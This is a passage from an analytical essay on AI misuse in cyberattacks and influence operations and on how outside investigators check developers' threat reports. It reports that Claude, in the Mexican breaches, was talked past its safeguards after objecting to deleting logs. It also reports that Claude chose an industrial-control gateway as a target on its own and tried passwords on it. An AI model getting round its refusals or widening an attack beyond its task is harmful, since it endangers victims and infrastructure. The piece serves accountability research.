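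There is little evidence of open-weight models in propaganda, but a finished post seldom shows which model wrote it, so evidence would be scarce even if their use were common.

When attackers use models from several companies, each company sees only part of the operation. In the Russian operation "Stop News", the operators broke scripts into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each one. They apparently gave these prompts to another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify. That company may have seen only harmless-looking descriptions of scenes.

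Attackers who use stolen API keys hide their requests in a real customer's traffic. Anthropic reports that one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue attacking a nonprofit organisation. The requests would have appeared to come from a paying business with an ordinary history. If that business normally sent 50,000 requests a day and the thief added 2,000, the total would rise by 4 percent, which could easily pass for a busy day.

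Classifiers can still flag the thief's requests, but the developer then has to work out whether they came from the customer's staff, one of the customer's users or an intruder. The customer may be better placed to notice the theft, because it knows what its software is supposed to do and pays the bill.

### The breaches of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found records that a hacker had left open on the internet while it was searching for traces of recent attacks. The records included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit listed the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments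 and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

Claude at first objected that instructions to delete logs were "red flags" in what was supposed to be authorised security testing. The hacker eventually got past the safeguards, and Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests the company learned of the campaign from Gambit, although it did not say whether its own systems had already flagged any of the accounts. Most of the damage was probably done by then, since Live Science dates the campaign from December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and Gambit published its findings on 24 February.

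OpenAI, which Gambit had contacted, said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused. It banned the accounts. But Gambit reported that the hacker had turned to ChatGPT for advice whenever Claude got stuck. The security company Dragos, which helped with the investigation, found that OpenAI's models had processed the stolen data and written structured reports in Spanish. These accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI was describing only the attempts it had identified. It may have missed requests to summarise a table of records, which look much less like hacking than questions about how to enter a network.

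Other companies then checked parts of the story. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a group the company had been tracking since late 2025. Trend Micro had found one of the group's servers, which exposed conversations with an AI agent. Those conversations showed the group breaking into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The first news reports about Gambit's findings matched what Trend Micro had seen, and the indicators of compromise in Gambit's later technical report confirmed that the two companies were describing the same group.

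This is much stronger support than most of the developers' own cases have. It isn't fully independent, because both companies relied partly on records the attackers left behind, and an AI agent that overstated its success could mislead both. Trend Micro did not name the six victims, so its findings can't settle the disputes over particular agencies. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied being breached, and SC Media reports that the tax authority dismissed the claims.

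The 195 million records can't each describe a different living resident, because Mexico has about 130 million people. They may include companies, people who have died and duplicates.

The OECD's public incident database adds little here. Its entry *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation that mentions the official denials but classifies the case as real harm based on "the report and expert analysis". Because the entry relies on Gambit's report, treating it as separate confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

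### What Claude contributed in Mexico

The Mexican case supports several of Anthropic's claims about how attackers use AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined more than 350 files from the attack on the Monterrey utility, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. They included a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and kept improving during the attack. The program's methods were already public, but Dragos judged that AI had cut the time to build such tools from days or weeks to hours.

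Dragos also found that Claude had picked out an industrial target on its own initiative, which developers' cases seldom show. The hacker had no apparent interest in industrial equipment and had asked Claude only to explore the utility's office network. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, judged it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the hacker had reached the industrial systems.

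The attack on the utility was a near miss of sorts, since the defence was apparently a single password that Claude didn't guess. The attack also weakens the general finding that people choose the targets, because although the hacker chose the utility, Claude picked out the most dangerous system inside it.

Trend Micro found that the group still supervised the agent, interrupting and correcting it whenever it went in the wrong direction. AI also played a smaller role in the break-ins than the list of victims suggests. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the campaign hit nine government agencies but that, according to Gambit, the attackers broke into several of the victims manually. For those victims, the uplift came from Claude's work after the break-in.

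The bans may not have ended the activity. Palo Alto Networks investigated an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and found related servers still running in June, almost four months after the bans became public. One hosted NextChat, a free program for using many models through a single chat window. An operator could use it to compare models' answers or switch to another model after a ban.

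Palo Alto Networks discussed Gambit's case as related to the later activity but did not say outright that the same people were responsible for both. CloudSEK, another security company, found an open folder on a server that also appears in Palo Alto Networks' investigation. It concluded only that the attacker it studied was following the example of the one in Gambit's case. The later activity could therefore be displacement or the work of imitators.

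### The attacks on FortiGate devices

Amazon's security team found another large campaign at about the same time. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These are firewalls, which control the traffic entering an organisation's network.

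The attacker got in through login pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices. In several organisations, the attacker then moved further into the network, stole complete databases of login details and looked for backup systems. Criminals often do this before using ransomware, but AWS did not report any.

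This is probably the best documented case of a weak attacker using AI against real victims. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. It had more to go on than chatbot requests, because it also had the attacker's working notes, which recorded repeated failures. The AI-written plans contained accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. The notes described the most important systems in one confirmed victim's network as "well-protected".

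The case somewhat strengthens the argument that AI helps less skilled attackers. Trying common passwords on exposed login pages takes little expertise, and criminals have had scripts for it for years. AI's larger contribution was the range of programs the attacker used to sort the results and plan what to do next. AWS thought this would once have taken a bigger and more skilled team. That is again an expert's estimate of what would have happened without AI, though from a company other than the model's developer.

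AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, but didn't name them. It also didn't say whether their developers had noticed the attacker or banned the accounts, so the case doesn't show how well the companies' detection worked.

| Case | How outsiders found it | What the developers had caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | Conversations and files that the hacker left online | Anthropic acted after investigating Gambit's claims; OpenAI said it had identified attempts |
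| FortiGate devices | The attacker's open server | Unknown, because AWS named no developer |
| Brazilian financial organisations | Scripts that an AI agent had written during the attacks | Unknown, because Trend Micro could not identify the model |

The Brazilian case comes from the same Trend Micro investigation. The company first wondered whether the attackers were the Mexican group, because they used many of the same tools, but the Brazilian attackers' files were in Portuguese rather than Spanish. It inferred that they had used an AI agent because scripts contained descriptions of the agent's reasoning.

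Investigators found most of these attackers because they were careless. Gambit, AWS, Trend Micro and CloudSEK all found material that attackers had left on open servers. Outside evidence is therefore biased towards careless attackers, as the developers' own evidence is. Outside investigators can catch a careless attacker whom the developer missed, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model and secures the server may escape both the developer and the investigators.

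### How common AI is in recorded breaches

Incident data should help here, because they start with victims rather than with users of a particular model. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecommunications company Verizon, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on police forces, insurers, law firms and companies that investigate break-ins. Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a security specialist's summary, puts the total at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries.

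None of the published summaries gives the share of those breaches that involved AI. The report's account of how attackers use AI comes from a separate set of 793 banned Claude users, which Verizon analysed with Anthropic. Guru and colleagues describe their study of 832 accounts as a longer analysis of the same work. Because of this overlap, the two reports can't confirm each other, even though an outside company published one of them.

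Verizon tested for novelty by comparing the techniques these users asked about with MITRE's catalogue of known malicious software. The median technique appeared in 55 known programs, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. This fits the view that attackers mostly used AI for familiar work. Verizon warned that the finding might be out of date by publication, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

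The meaning of one number from this analysis has changed as people repeated it. Munera reports that the median user sought help with about 15 techniques. TechTarget says attackers use AI across 15 techniques, which sounds like the total for all attackers, and Verizon's own web page gives the figure as "15%". Guru and colleagues counted 482 techniques across their accounts and a median of 16 per account, so Munera's reading is almost certainly right.

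Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, also links AI to a rise in break-ins through software flaws. These accounted for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Attackers may well have used AI to exploit flaws faster, but slower repairs could also explain some of the increase. The median time to fix flaws on a US government list of those being exploited rose from 32 to 43 days.

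In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The report drew on more than 500,000 hours of work on incidents that year, and the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and badly run systems. Investigators can usually see how an intruder got in, but not whether a model wrote the code, so the report is better evidence about the causes of breaches than about how many attackers use AI.

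IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". That share had risen 56 percent in a year, which implies it was about 16 percent the year before. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Most of the AI-enabled breaches involved impersonation with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) or AI-enabled malware.

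| Source | What it covers | How common AI was |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches | No share in the published summaries |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations in 2025 | Not the direct cause of breaches in general |
| IBM | 602 organisations that suffered breaches | One in four malicious breaches |
| FBI | Complaints from the public in 2025 | About 2 percent of complaints |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If an attacker uses AI to get through a firewall with a weak password, IBM would count the breach as AI-enabled, while Mandiant would count it as a basic security failure. Breached companies may also be no better at noticing AI than people who file complaints with the FBI, and IBM's emphasis on deepfakes suggests that its figure overrepresents the uses people can recognise.

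IBM also reported that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general. AI may not be the reason, because the attacks were most concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. If attackers who use AI tend to target banks, their breaches would be expensive whatever tools they used.

### How outsiders corrected the Stop News rating

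Outside researchers can also correct a developer's judgement. In October 2024, OpenAI put "Stop News" in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because websites in the UK appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with the operation. Such partnerships would have meant that real publishers were showing its content to their readers.

VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation had exploited technical flaws to put material on the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI accepted the correction a year later and lowered its assessment to Category Two.

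OpenAI could see from its logs what the model had written, but not whether a website's owner had agreed to publish it. Other ratings, such as the one for "Trolling Stone" in Argentina, may depend on similar assumptions about how an article got onto a site.

Evidence from VIGINUM also suggests that Stop News cut back on AI-generated images rather than making them elsewhere. OpenAI saw the operation generate far fewer images with its models in 2025 than in 2024, but that alone could have meant that the operators had switched to other tools. VIGINUM looked at what the operation published and found that its use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI exposed it. The operators did, however, begin using other companies' tools to make videos.

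Developers have also added to one another's accounts. For example, Anthropic's reporting let OpenAI recognise the actor behind "A2Z". Neither company could have learned from its own records alone that the same actor had used both companies' models. Such links make an actor's history more complete, but they don't verify either company's account of its own case, because neither company can inspect the other's logs.

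### OpenAI's stake in the data-centre debate

OpenAI's June 2026 report shows why a company's interests matter. OpenAI needs very large data centres, and many Americans worry that such centres will raise electricity prices. The report describes a Chinese operation, "Data Center Bandwagon", that used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images blaming data centres for higher bills. Fake accounts posted the comments and images on X with links to real news stories about the power grid.

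A second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI tied it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. In that part of its report, OpenAI was investigating accounts that had targeted it.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise both operations. The report's language could lead a reader to think that opposition to data centres was largely a foreign invention. The report calls the campaign's target "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", although its evidence concerns a small number of posts that hardly anyone noticed.

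On the central question, however, OpenAI reported facts that worked against its interest. It called the American debate legitimate, said the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion and found no meaningful breakout. It rated Tech and Tariffs as Category One and did not rate the data-centre campaign separately. OpenAI has also reported on low-reach campaigns about subjects in which it has no obvious stake, so its decision to publish is weak evidence of bias on its own.

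The evidence is strongest where OpenAI could match posts on X to text from its own model. It is weaker for the claims about stolen ChatGPT data, because none of the accounts that made them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected these accounts to the operation through their behaviour, such as reposting its content and quoting the same post within a few hours. X seems to have suspended several of them independently, which supports the conclusion that they were fake, but not that they belonged to the Chinese operation.

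Outside investigators have financial interests too. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first account of the Mexican breaches. IBM sells security software and reported that companies using AI for security saved almost $2 million per breach. Amazon's decision not to name the AI services in the FortiGate case is harder to interpret because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to prefer claims that a competitor or a public agency has been able to check, though they don't make the findings false.

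### What would make reports checkable

The Mexican case shows how much technical indicators can help. Trend Micro strongly suspected from news reports that it was tracking the same group, and the indicators confirmed the match. Critics of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report had asked for such indicators. For an influence operation, the equivalent would be a list of accounts and web addresses, with saved copies in case a platform removes them.

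Indicators of an attack, such as server addresses, have limits. AWS published two addresses but warned that looking for the attacker's tools would not work well, because legitimate security testers use the same tools. An attacker can also abandon an address within days. Even a perfect match shows only that an attack happened and doesn't reveal what AI did in it.

Checking what an AI model did in an attack requires access to its prompts and outputs. Dragos and Trend Micro could judge what Claude had done in Mexico because the attackers had exposed their files. Usually only the developer has these records, and they may contain victims' personal data or working attack code. A developer could let a few independent researchers read them under confidentiality rules and publish their own conclusions. The researchers would need to choose some of the cases themselves, or the developer could show them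 only the cases it handled best.

Reports would also be more useful if developers counted the cases that outsiders brought to them. Suppose outsiders discover 20 operations that used one company's model, and the company had already banned eight of them before hearing from anyone. Its detection rate for operations of that kind would be about 40 percent. The rate for careful attackers would probably be lower, because outsiders mostly find careless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI could start by stating when they first flagged the accounts in the Mexican case.

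### Reporting laws in California and New York

State laws now require some reporting, but they cover very little of the misuse described here. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Misuse qualifies mainly when it leads to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

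Even a disaster that large counts only if the model contributed in certain ways. For example, it counts if the model gave expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also counts if the model carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight. An attack could therefore fall outside the definition if the attacker approves the important steps, as GTG-1002's operators did. The definition doesn't mention influence operations.

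New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, so it will speed up reports without adding many. The public will see little of what developers report in California, because the state's emergency services office is to publish only anonymous, combined information.

The hacker in the Mexican case supervised the agent throughout, and nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If Anthropic had discovered the breaches before Gambit did, probably neither law would have required it to report them.
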